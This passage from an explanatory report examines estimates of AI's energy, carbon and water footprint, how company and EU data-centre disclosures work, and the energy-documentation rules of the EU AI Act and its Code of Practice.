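| Carbon intensity | About 0.43 kg/kWh | 0.43 kg/kWh | None | 3.2 t |

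The first two rows reflect a misread procedure. To save time, Google's researchers tested candidates on a small stand-in task and trained only the best ones at full size, but Strubell and colleagues assumed that all the training was at full size. That made the estimate 18.7 times too high. Differences in the chip and data centre multiplied the error by a further 4.7.

The 2019 paper also lists the search as 32,623 hours on a TPU, almost exactly the number in Google's records, but gives no emissions for that line because Google hadn't published the chip's power draw. Patterson and colleagues measured it at 208 watts. With that one figure and their own PUE and carbon intensity, Strubell and colleagues would have estimated 4.6 tonnes. Without it, they had to recalculate the search for P100s, and the misreading occurred in that recalculation.

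Comparing the two lines would have revealed the problem. The P100 version takes 2.2 million chip-hours, 67 times as many as the TPU version, although the TPU's peak speed is only 2.4 times as high. Outsiders should estimate a figure in two ways where they can, even if they can't complete one of the estimates.

Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, describe how the number spread. One of the 2019 paper's authors posted a table containing the estimate on Twitter, many people shared it, and outlets including *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* reported it. Readers took it as the footprint of training any AI model. The same table gives 192 pounds for training the large Transformer once, about 1/3,300 of the figure for the search. Developers also run such searches rarely and reuse the results. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the improved design from the search saved 48.5 tonnes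 in training a single later Google model.

The "five cars" figure, which was far too high for the search it described, is far too low for the large models that people now have in mind. Luccioni and colleagues cite 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 family, 40 times as much.

### Three watt-hours per question

A second famous estimate is that a question to ChatGPT uses about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. A paper published that October multiplied this by 0.3 watt-hours, a figure for one search from a 2009 Google blog post. The search figure was 14 years old, Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and his remark was about cost, not necessarily electricity.

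The number's origin isn't entirely clear, however. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, say the same paper's 3 watt-hours was calculated from the A100's specifications and a model with 175 billion parameters.

Luccioni and colleagues read 100 articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison, and another 22 gave other precise numbers. None of these 75 articles mentioned uncertainty, and some cited no source. Only five called for caution or more transparency. Nine also repeated the "five cars" claim, four years after Google's correction.

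Company figures followed within months. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, and in August Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini app. This time an outside estimate came close. Epoch AI had already put a typical ChatGPT query at 0.3 watt-hours, reasonably assuming about 100 billion active parameters and Nvidia's H100 chip.

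These figures are about a tenth of the old estimate of 3 watt-hours, but that estimate may still have been right when it appeared. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well above the figure that journalists were repeating. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether ChatGPT was more or less efficient than Gemini at the time.

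### What a company counts

Google's 0.24 watt-hours depends on what it includes. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the figure in the narrower way common in earlier studies, counting only busy accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. That gave 0.10:

| What the figure includes | Watt-hours per median prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
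| Accelerators, in all data centres | 0.14 |
| Plus host processors and memory | 0.20 |
| Plus idle machines | 0.22 |
| Plus cooling and power supply | 0.24 |

The host processors are the ordinary chips that feed work to the accelerators, and they add the largest increase. The idle machines are spare capacity that Google keeps running for sudden demand or breakdowns. The wider count is 2.4 times the narrower one, although the model works the same way in both.

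OpenAI's 0.34 Wh can't be compared with either number, because Altman didn't explain what it covers. If it includes everything that Google counts, it is 1.4 times Google's figure. If it covers only accelerators, scaling it up by Google's proportions gives about 0.58 Wh, or 2.4 times Google's figure.

Altman also gave an average, whereas Google gave a median, which ignores the few prompts that use the most energy. Google's median is also unusual. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, rank the models by it, and report the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. If a model that uses little energy handles just over half of the prompts, the energy used by the heavier models has no effect on the figure. Part of the 33-fold fall could therefore come from a change in which model handles the middle prompt.

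The carbon and water figures are even harder to compare. Google's estimate of 0.03 grams of CO₂-equivalent per prompt uses a market-based emission factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. With its location-based factor of 345 grams, the estimate would be about 0.09 grams. Mistral's 1.14 grams is 38 times the market-based estimate and about 12 times the location-based one, but it is for a 400-token answer, and Google doesn't give the length of its median answer. Google's 0.26 millilitres of water covers only cooling at its own sites. Water consumed at power stations would add about 0.3 millilitres at the rate for Olmo 3's site in Texas.

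Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released a method called CLEER that month to fill the gap. CLEER runs open models on known hardware and matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. By its estimates, the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30. It also estimates that a typical session with an AI agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat, and a heavy session more than 100 times as much.

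The Sustainable AI Group calibrates its *CLEER Dashboard* against the few company disclosures that exist, so the dashboard's agreement with them is not an independent check. By default, it assumes a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas turbines at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, while Google reports a PUE of 1.09 and 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. For the same computing electricity, the dashboard's defaults give a carbon figure nine times as high as Google's values do.

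### Which missing figure matters most

Wang and colleagues attribute 66% of the uncertainty in their estimates to training compute, 27% to hardware and buildings, and 7% to the grid. They got these shares by varying the three inputs by 30%, 20% and 10% respectively. Squaring those percentages and scaling them to add up to 100 gives 64, 29 and 7, so the shares mostly follow from the assumed variations. A 10% variation is also very small for the grid, given that 99% of the developers didn't name a region.

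An estimate of training energy can depend heavily on the type of chip, as it does for GPT-3. OpenAI privately gave Patterson and colleagues the speed and power of its Nvidia V100s and the data centre's PUE, from which they calculated that training used 1,287 megawatt-hours. (The speed is 19.7% of the chip's peak, so the MFU of 19.6% that Falk and colleagues quote probably comes from OpenAI after all.) An outsider who knew only the training compute and the chip could use Wang and colleagues' standard values for a V100 and get about 1,200 megawatt-hours. An outsider who didn't know the chip would use their default, the A100, and get about 460, little more than a third of the figure based on OpenAI's data.

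The ranking below compares a high and a low case from the evidence for each missing figure, assuming that everything else is known. Typical errors are smaller. For example, the 13.7 for chips comes from *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), a follow-up by Patterson and others, which compares a general-purpose GPU that Google used in 2017 with Google's own 2021 chip. Knowing when a run took place rules out part of that range.

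If a developer publishes a run's measured electricity use, including the building's overhead, outsiders can estimate its carbon emissions without knowing the procedure, the chip, the MFU or the PUE, though they still need the location. To estimate the run's metal use, they still need the GPU-hours and the chip type.

| Missing figure | Estimate affected | Possible effect | What the range compares |
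|---|---|---|---|
| Type of use | Energy per session | Over 100× | Heavy agent session and typical chat, by CLEER's estimates |
| Which model answered | Energy per query | Over 30× | Models given the same task, by CLEER's estimates |
| What the computing job consisted of | Training energy | 18.7× | Assumed and actual architecture search |
| Location | Carbon | 16× | Grids of Poland and France |
| Chip type | Training energy | 13.7× | Nvidia P100 and Google TPU v4 |
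| Service life | Metals | 6× | One year and six years |
| Whether clean-power contracts count | Carbon | 3.7× | Google's location-based and market-based rates |
| MFU, if GPU-hours are missing | Training energy and metals | 2.8× | 20% and 55% |
| What the company counted | Energy per query | 2.4× | Google's narrow and wide figures |
| PUE | Energy and carbon | 1.4× | 1.58 and 1.10 |

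## What data-centre operators report

Data-centre operators measure several figures that outsiders have to guess for a training run, including the building's PUE, water use and total electricity use. Some companies publish these figures in annual sustainability reports, and since 2024 the EU has required all but the smallest data centres to report them to a database.

These figures can't show a single model's footprint, because a data centre runs many jobs at once and the building's meters record only the total. A training run that used 32.8 gigawatt-hours, as Morand and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, would amount to 1.5% of the electricity that Microsoft's data centres in Des Moines, Iowa, used in the year to June 2025, and nobody could pick it out of the total. But anyone who knows where a run took place can use the site's own PUE and water rate instead of industry averages, and the site's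 total is an upper limit on what the run consumed.

### Company sustainability reports

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for about two thirds of the power capacity in a ranking of 15 large data-centre companies, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). All four publish environmental reports, but no common standard sets what the reports contain. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranked them on transparency alone in July 2026. Meta came first, Google and Microsoft were about level, and Amazon came last.

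Microsoft had just begun to publish electricity and water use by location, and its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists 29 locations for the year to June 2025. The last column of this selection is water use divided by electricity use.

| Location | Electricity (MWh) | Water withdrawn (million litres) | Litres withdrawn per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton, Virginia | 3,113,847 | 362 | 0.12 |
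| Des Moines, Iowa | 2,152,335 | 264 | 0.12 |
| Quincy, Washington | 1,381,569 | 1,292 | 0.94 |
| Dublin | 1,308,581 | 18 | 0.014 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 954,206 | 981 | 1.03 |
| Singapore | 338,845 | 423 | 1.25 |
| Jakarta | 22,172 | 84 | 3.8 |

A run of 6,800 megawatt-hours, the estimate for Llama 4 Scout, would withdraw about 7,000 cubic metres of water at the Phoenix rate and about 90 at the Dublin rate. (Withdrawal is more than consumption, because some of the water goes back to the sewer. Across the whole company, Microsoft consumed 62% of what it withdrew.)

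The list covers only data centres that Microsoft owns and controls, and its 29 locations add up to 15.9 of the company's 37.0 terawatt-hours, or 43%. Most of the rest presumably went to buildings that Microsoft rents. Deloitte reviewed the company-wide totals, but not the figures by location. No table separates AI from Microsoft's other computing, and the figures were already a year old when published.

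Microsoft's totals also show how much market-based emissions depend on clean-power purchases. In the year to June 2025, its electricity use rose by 24% and its location-based emissions by 21%, while its market-based emissions rose from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes, probably because it stopped buying short-term clean-power certificates in February 2025 and counted none for the year. It still reports that 100% of its electricity was "direct renewable", but that figure includes the renewable part of the ordinary grid supply. Its own generation and long-term contracts covered 93%.

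Operators probably report emissions from making AI hardware under capital goods, a category that covers buildings, machinery and other long-lived purchases. Microsoft reported 9.0 million tonnes in this category, 44% more than a year earlier, but doesn't say how much came from accelerators. Morand and colleagues estimated that making every Nvidia AI card sold worldwide in a year emitted about 0.7 million tonnes. Unless that estimate is far too low, most of Microsoft's capital goods emissions must come from other purchases.

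Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that Google's carbon emissions rose by 16%. Google (2026) reports that its water projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons (29 million cubic metres), or 78% of the freshwater it consumed. This implies that it consumed about 37 million cubic metres, four and a half times as much as Microsoft.

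Google publishes no company-wide water-efficiency figure because, it says, a global average would hide its site-by-site approach to water risk. De Vries-Gao calculated from Google's data that the company would rank last of the four. Google's objection to averages is reasonable, since Microsoft's locations differ so much that an average describes none of them, but it is a reason to publish a rate for each site.

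Amazon reports the best water-efficiency figure of the four, in litres per kilowatt-hour, but doesn't disclose how much electricity it uses, so outsiders can't calculate its total water use. Its chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint, and that Amazon would welcome a single standard.

Only Meta reports the water consumed in generating its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculates from its 2025 disclosures that this was about 24 times the amount used at its data centres. This ratio is a poor guide to other companies' water use. Applied to Google's 0.26 millilitres of cooling water for a prompt of 0.24 watt-hours, it would imply about 26 litres per kilowatt-hour at the power stations, 20 times the rate behind Olmo 3. Meta's ratio is high partly because it uses very little water on site, so litres per kilowatt-hour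 would be a safer figure to borrow. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, doubts that it's fair to hold technology companies responsible for this water, but thinks that counting it would push them towards wind and solar power.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The companies that develop many of the leading models publish far less than the companies that own the data centres. In August 2026 Raimonde and Maxwell reported for Bloomberg that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, set a net-zero target or published a sustainability report, although both were preparing to go public. Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal.

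SpaceX, which owns xAI, had already gone public. It revised its filing to list water scarcity as a business risk, but the filing doesn't address emissions. At the time, gas turbines, some without clean-air permits, were powering its data centres around Memphis. Todd Cort, who lectures on sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss such a risk when no rule requires it and shareholders don't ask.

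California's law SB 253 applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. From November 2026, they must report Scope 1 emissions, from fuel they burn themselves, and Scope 2 emissions, from the energy they buy, including for operations outside California. Anthropic hired the carbon-accounting company Watershed to prepare, and OpenAI said it was working with its data-centre partners.

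The first reports may contain very little. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so they could class its emissions as Scope 3, the category for suppliers and customers, which California doesn't expect to require companies to report until 2027. Microsoft, Amazon and the other companies they rent from presumably already count the electricity in their own totals, without naming the customer. Even a full report would give only a single company-wide total for training, experiments and answering customers.

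For now, financial filings are more informative. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed for other developers, the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 would buy 3.0 to 5.9 billion GPU-hours. At about 1.13 kilowatts per GPU, including the server and network, and a PUE of 1.2, that would use 4 to 8 terawatt-hours of electricity. This estimate is crude because Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, which have different prices and power draws, but it is more than anyone could work out from the company's environmental disclosures.

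### What the EU requires operators to report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report on every data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined nominal power of at least 500 kilowatts. About 50 servers with eight H100s each would reach that threshold. Operators report separately for each physical location, and on a campus with several data centres, each operator reports its own.

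Operators had to report for the first time by 15 September 2024, then by 15 May 2025, and by the same date every year since. Each report covers the previous calendar year. It goes to a national system where the member state has one, and otherwise straight to a European database. The annexes to the regulation list these items:

| Subject | What the operator reports | Use in estimating a model's footprint |
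|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type, date of opening, back-up levels for power and cooling | Municipality points to the grid |
| Size | Installed computing power, total floor area, computer-room floor area | Ceiling on the computing load |
| Energy | Total consumption, with back-up generators listed separately; consumption of computing equipment | PUE |
| Grid services | Whether the site supports the grid; battery capacity offered to it | None |
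| Water | Total input, drinking-water input | WUE, counted as water taken in |
| Cooling and heat | Heat reused elsewhere, its temperature, air temperature set for the equipment, refrigerants, local need for cooling | Explains the PUE |
| Renewable electricity | Total, and the parts from certificates, purchase contracts and on-site generation | Market-based emissions |
| Equipment capacity | Rated performance of servers, storage in petabytes | Little (see below) |
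| Data traffic | Bandwidth and volume, in and out | None |

The database then calculates four ratios: PUE, WUE, the share of energy reused as heat and the share of renewable energy. The list doesn't include greenhouse gas emissions, so anyone with access would have to calculate them from a data centre's location and energy use. It also doesn't include accelerators, AI or the type of work done.

The indicator for servers measures their capacity rather than how much they were used. It is the sum of their ratings on SERT, a standard test of server efficiency. Operators have to report it only for servers installed after the regulation took effect on 6 June 2024, so they can omit it for a hall filled before then. They must also estimate the share of the floor area that the figure covers. The regulation lets them replace a test result with a value from a table of CPU part numbers, which suggests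 that the Commission had ordinary processors in mind and not GPUs.

No indicator records how fully operators use their servers. The directive behind the regulation does list "power utilisation" among the things to measure, and an official with access to the data could calculate a version of it:

Average load = energy used by computing equipment ÷ (installed computing power × hours in the year)

This figure is power draw as a share of rated power, so it is weak evidence of MFU. The H100 server tested at Brookhaven drew 18% of its rated power when idle and 78% during training. A hall of such servers with an average load of 48% might have trained models for half the year and stood idle for the other half, or run lighter work throughout. The figure is also unreliable because an operator that can't determine its installed power may report the maximum load the building can support.

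The EU regulation calculates water usage effectiveness (WUE) by dividing the water that enters a site by the electricity used for computing, whereas assessments of model training usually count only the water consumed. For a company with Microsoft's overall ratio of withdrawal to consumption, the EU figure would be 1.6 times as high as one based on consumption.

### The first reporting rounds

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) cites EU data showing that about 770 data centres had reported, only 36% of those required to, which implies some 2,100 eligible sites. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable, so usable figures may exist for fewer than three in ten eligible sites. The rules for the first round also let operators leave out energy or water figures they couldn't measure for technical reasons, if they explained why.

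The Commission had the Austrian research institute AIT, the Borderstep Institute and the consultancy EY analyse the results, and it published their assessment in 2025. It then used the data to set the thresholds for a rating scheme. The March 2026 draft of that scheme, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), puts the average PUE in Europe at an estimated 1.6 and the best achievable average at 1.2, a difference equal to 25% of a data centre's electricity use. The 1.6 matches an estimate for 2023 that predates the database, so it may not come from operators' reports. The draft leaves blank the total electricity and water use of EU data centres, although operators had reported twice by then.

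### Who may see the figures for one site

The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU. It breaks a country's averages down by size or type of data centre only if the group contains at least three sites. The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so a gigawatt campus would be grouped with 10-megawatt sites.

Under Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation, the Commission and national governments must keep everything they receive about an individual data centre confidential, because it affects the owner's and operator's commercial interests. Read literally, the rule covers the data centre's name.

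Schmidt and Joyner, of the journalism group Investigate Europe, traced this clause to the industry. The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, provided for publication in aggregated form. In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both proposed adding the same article, which classified all information on individual sites as confidential. The final text, in March, included the article almost word for word.

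The Commission answered that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An anonymous official added that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and adopted a text that reflected them. Both accounts could be true, because the first draft already kept single-site figures out of the published data, and the new clause blocked the remaining way to get them, a request under freedom-of-information law. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the data confidential.

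Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Several cited the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who served for 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, couldn't recall a comparable case in two decades. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam accepts that some of the data may deserve protection but argues that authorities should decide this case by case.

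The regulation's recitals, the paragraphs that give its reasons, support Irion's objection. They note that the underlying directive requires operators to make their information public, except where the law protects trade and business secrets. They then conclude that everything in the database must stay confidential, which extends an exception for some of the data to all of it. Article 5(5) also binds only the Commission and governments, so it doesn't prevent operators from publishing their own figures, which the recitals say they should do.

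People close to the Commission say its internal reason for the confidentiality clause is that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Almost two thirds of operators still didn't report with the clause in force, though perhaps even fewer would have reported without it.

Microsoft told Investigate Europe that it supported more openness while protecting confidential business information. Three months later it published the electricity and water use of nine European locations, including Dublin and Hollands Kroon in the Netherlands. These figures may combine several buildings, and they do not describe the equipment inside. But residents near a data centre most want to know its total electricity and water use, and Microsoft evidently decided that it could publish these totals without serious harm to its business.

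In its March 2026 draft, the Commission proposed to amend Article 5(5) rather than repeal it. The amendment would release information about a site only as it appears on a new public label, and would keep the rest confidential.

### The label

The label resembles the ones on refrigerators. After each reporting round, the database would automatically generate one for every data centre that had reported. European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), also from March, sets out two scales from A to G:

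| Class | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 0.1 |
| B | 1.15–1.25 | 0.1–0.2 |
| C | 1.25–1.35 | 0.2–0.4 |
| D | 1.35–1.5 | 0.4–0.6 |
| E | 1.5–1.7 | 0.6–0.8 |
| F | 1.7–1.9 | 0.8–1.0 |
| G | Above 1.9 | Above 1.0 |

The March text has an error in its water formula, which divides cubic metres by kilowatt-hours instead of by megawatt-hours, as the 2024 regulation did. Under the formula as written, a site could use 100 litres per kilowatt-hour and still get an A. The July version gives the scale in litres, which is plainly what the Commission meant.

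The label would also show the data centre's name, operator, location, size category and opening date, the sources of its renewable electricity, the local need for cooling, and whether it supports the grid or could supply waste heat. It would not show total electricity, total water or installed power. The Commission also proposed replacing the municipality with a larger statistical region.

The label would modestly help someone estimate the electricity used by a training run. Every PUE class except G spans a range of 15% or less, so an outsider who knew which building was used could get much closer than with the world-average PUE. The water classes help less with the heaviest users, because G has no upper limit. By Microsoft's own figures, its Dublin sites withdraw so little water that they would be in class A, while those in Madrid, at 0.66 litres per kilowatt-hour of total electricity, would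 get an E or worse.

In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), Uptime Institute expected operators to accept the label's simplified design, but criticised it for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment. A data centre whose accelerators stood idle for half the year could still earn an A. The Commission will consider indicators for the equipment's energy performance, and auditing of the reported data, in a later review.

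The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes:

- Nuclear power gets its own indicator, next to renewables.
- Certificates for clean electricity no longer have to match the time of consumption, and they can come from a neighbouring part of the power market. A separate indicator covers new power plants and does require matching in time.
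- Operators have to measure the computing equipment's electricity at the rack.

The PUE formula suggests that measuring at the rack would raise the value slightly, because a meter closer to the servers leaves wiring losses out of the computing load. Linklaters expects the opposite, that measuring at the rack will improve PUE values.

The European Commission adopted and published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, and the first review by the end of 2028.

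On the day the scheme was adopted, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, criticised it in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). The complaint about geography has some basis, since cooling takes more energy in Seville than in Stockholm and the scale is the same for both. The March draft partly addressed this by putting the local need for cooling on the label and attaching a document that explains how climate affects PUE.

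So far the EU requires operators only to report, so a data centre in class G breaks no rule. The Commission is preparing minimum performance standards, with a public consultation open until 14 December. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) dates the proposal to the second quarter of 2027 and describes a 24-month supporting study that began in early 2026, so the proposal would come out before the study is finished. The political direction is also uncertain. In late November, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft, while the EU is aiming to triple its data-centre capacity.

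### National rules and the United States

Member states can run their own reporting systems and pass the results to the European database. The March draft would require these systems to apply the same automatic error checks as the database. The Commission consulted national rules including Germany's Energy Efficiency Act and a French decree of 2019.

The United States has no comparable public scheme for individual buildings. Axios found in July that no law required companies to disclose many details of AI's environmental impact. The federal trend is towards less disclosure, since the Securities and Exchange Commission has moved to scrap its climate reporting rules. The remaining sources are disclosures under California's law, which covers companies rather than individual sites, and what operators choose to publish. Boris Gamazaychikov of the Sustainable AI Group told Axios that he expected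 no regulation soon and thought pressure from business customers would do more.

The sources compare as follows for someone who wants figures for one building:

| Source | Who can see it | Electricity | Water | PUE | AI shown separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2026 figures by location | Public | Total | Total withdrawn | No | No |
| EU database | Commission and national authorities | Total and computing equipment | Total taken in | Yes | No |
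| EU label, from 2027 | Public | No | Class only | Class only | No |
| California's SB 253 | Public | No, company-wide emissions only | No | No | No |

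## What the law requires of model developers

Data-centre rules produce figures for buildings, while the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires many model developers to record the computing and energy used for each model. They keep these records for regulators, and the public can't see them.

### Who has to document what

The duty applies to providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's overview, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as examples, and notes that the duty does not apply to companies that only use someone else's model. The European Commission's guidelines set the lower limit at about 10²³ FLOPs of training compute for models that produce language or turn text into images or video. Of the nine models whose hardware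 wear Falk and colleagues calculated, only Pythia falls below this limit.

Annex XI of the Act lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Point 2(d) covers the training time and the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOPs. Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", which a provider may estimate from the computational resources if it doesn't know the actual figure. The annex has no entry for emissions, water or materials.

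Free and open-source models are exempt if the developer publishes the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk". Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above this threshold. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, is below it, as is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose 2.1 million H100-hours would make only 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs even at the chips' peak speed. Lawmakers considered open models transparent enough already, but released parameters don't show how many chip-hours or how much electricity a training run used. The exemption lets developers choose whether to disclose those figures.

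The Act's systemic-risk classification gives developers only a weak incentive to keep energy consumption low. White & Case see an incentive because energy consumption can count towards the classification. But the Act lists training energy as a possible stand-in for training compute, and the presumption of systemic risk depends on FLOPs alone. A developer that switched to more efficient chips would use less electricity and still cross the threshold at the same point.

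### The documentation form, field by field

The details are in a Code of Practice that nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) lists what signatories must have on file when they put a model on the EU market. They can record it in the *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies a different level of detail for each reader. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the most detail.

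| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – |
| Training time | Wall-clock days, and hardware days for each type of chip, to one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months | – |
| Training compute | FLOPs, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
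| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, or "N/A" | The same | – |
| Compute for inference | FLOPs for a benchmark task, to two significant figures | The same | – |

Hardware days are the most useful entry for estimating a footprint. They count each chip separately, so a thousand chips working for ten days is 10,000 hardware days, and multiplying by 24 gives GPU-hours. The form's example of 4 × 10⁵ Nvidia A100 days and 2 × 10⁵ H100 days equals 9.6 million and 4.8 million GPU-hours. Dividing hardware days by wall-clock days gives the average number of chips in use.

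The same entry is enough for a material footprint, apart from the service life. With a six-year life, 4 × 10⁵ A100 days use up about 183 cards, which contain 250 kilograms of copper. (The H100 days can't be converted in the same way without a list of that board's elements.)

One significant figure is a low standard for hardware days, because other estimates depend on them. Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million GPU-hours are 1.285 million hardware days, which a developer could enter as 1 × 10⁶. That converts back to 24 million GPU-hours, which is 22% too low. DeepSeek-V3's hours would come out 14% too low. The minimum for compute is two significant figures, although developers usually know their GPU-hours more exactly than their FLOPs because GPU-hours are billed.

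The form has no field for model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), but the AI Office could calculate an average by dividing the reported compute by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the reported hardware days. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 33% with the exact hours and 39% with the rounded ones. The calculation works only if both fields cover the same period, and if the run used one type of chip or the developer splits the compute by chip type.

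The parameter and dataset size fields don't give an official enough information to check the reported compute against 6 × parameters × tokens. The parameter field covers total rather than active parameters, and Reflection's Beam has 21 times as many total parameters as active ones. The dataset size differs from the number of tokens processed if the model went through some of the text more than once.

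### What a valid energy figure can leave out

Developers can enter either measured or estimated training energy on the form, and they describe their method in a recommended 100 words. No rule specifies which equipment the figure must cover. For Llama 4 Scout, 3,500 megawatt-hours (the GPUs at rated power) and 6,800 megawatt-hours (with servers, network and building) would both be acceptable. The description of the method should tell an official which equipment is included, which makes the form an improvement on most model cards, but figures covering different equipment still wouldn't be comparable.

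Development compute is a bigger gap. For training time, the form asks the developer to describe "what period is being measured", which leaves the choice of period to the developer. The Olmo 3 family took 1.5 million GPU-hours in its final runs and 8.3 million in all, and either figure could go on the form with a suitable description. The compute and energy fields have no line for describing the period.

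Location is missing, so carbon emissions and water use can't be calculated. PUE, water use, service life and the impact of making the chips are also missing. The AI Office may ask signatories for additional information, but only where its tasks under the Act require it, and calculating a model's carbon footprint isn't obviously one of those tasks.

The fields still cover much more than the makers of closed models publish. An official with a completed form for GPT-6 Astra would know how much compute, which types of chip and how many hours its training used, which no one outside OpenAI and its suppliers can look up.

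### Who can see it

Signatories send their documentation to the AI Office only when it asks. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only strictly necessary items. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies that build products on the model get some of the documentation without asking, but not the entries on compute or energy.

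MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) says that the law requires providers to "disclose" their energy consumption, but "document" would be more accurate. The Code encourages signatories to consider making some of the information public, which a signatory can do and still decide not to publish anything.

The documentation may matter more in the long run, because signatories must keep old versions until ten years after a model goes on the market. If the EU ever decided to publish energy figures, the historical data should exist, at least for models the duty covers.

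### When the answer is "N/A"

If a developer can't estimate its training energy because a compute or hardware provider withholds critical information, the developer may enter "N/A" but should state what type of information it lacks.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature, objected as soon as the final Code appeared. He wanted the Commission to fix the clause when it assessed whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission approved the Code in August 2025 with the clause intact. In October Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption breaks the Act's binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files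 complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

His reading fits the text better. Annex XI gives the provider only two options: report its known energy use or, if that is unknown, estimate it from computational resources. A developer that knows its hardware days can make that estimate from rated power and typical overheads. For a run on H100s, the estimate would be perhaps 10–30% too high, which is far better than no figure.

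The clause makes sense in one situation, when a developer rents a cloud company's own chips and may not know their power draw. Strubell and colleagues had this problem with Google's TPUs. Even then, as a customer the developer can negotiate for the figures in its contract, although a small developer has less leverage.

The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only judge the Code as a whole and could not amend individual parts. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, then asked the Commission to justify that position and answer the specific concerns about energy reporting. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, as Lagodinsky had proposed. Such an act is a binding decision that would give the Code general validity across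 the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* dates the opening of the inquiry to 19 February 2026.

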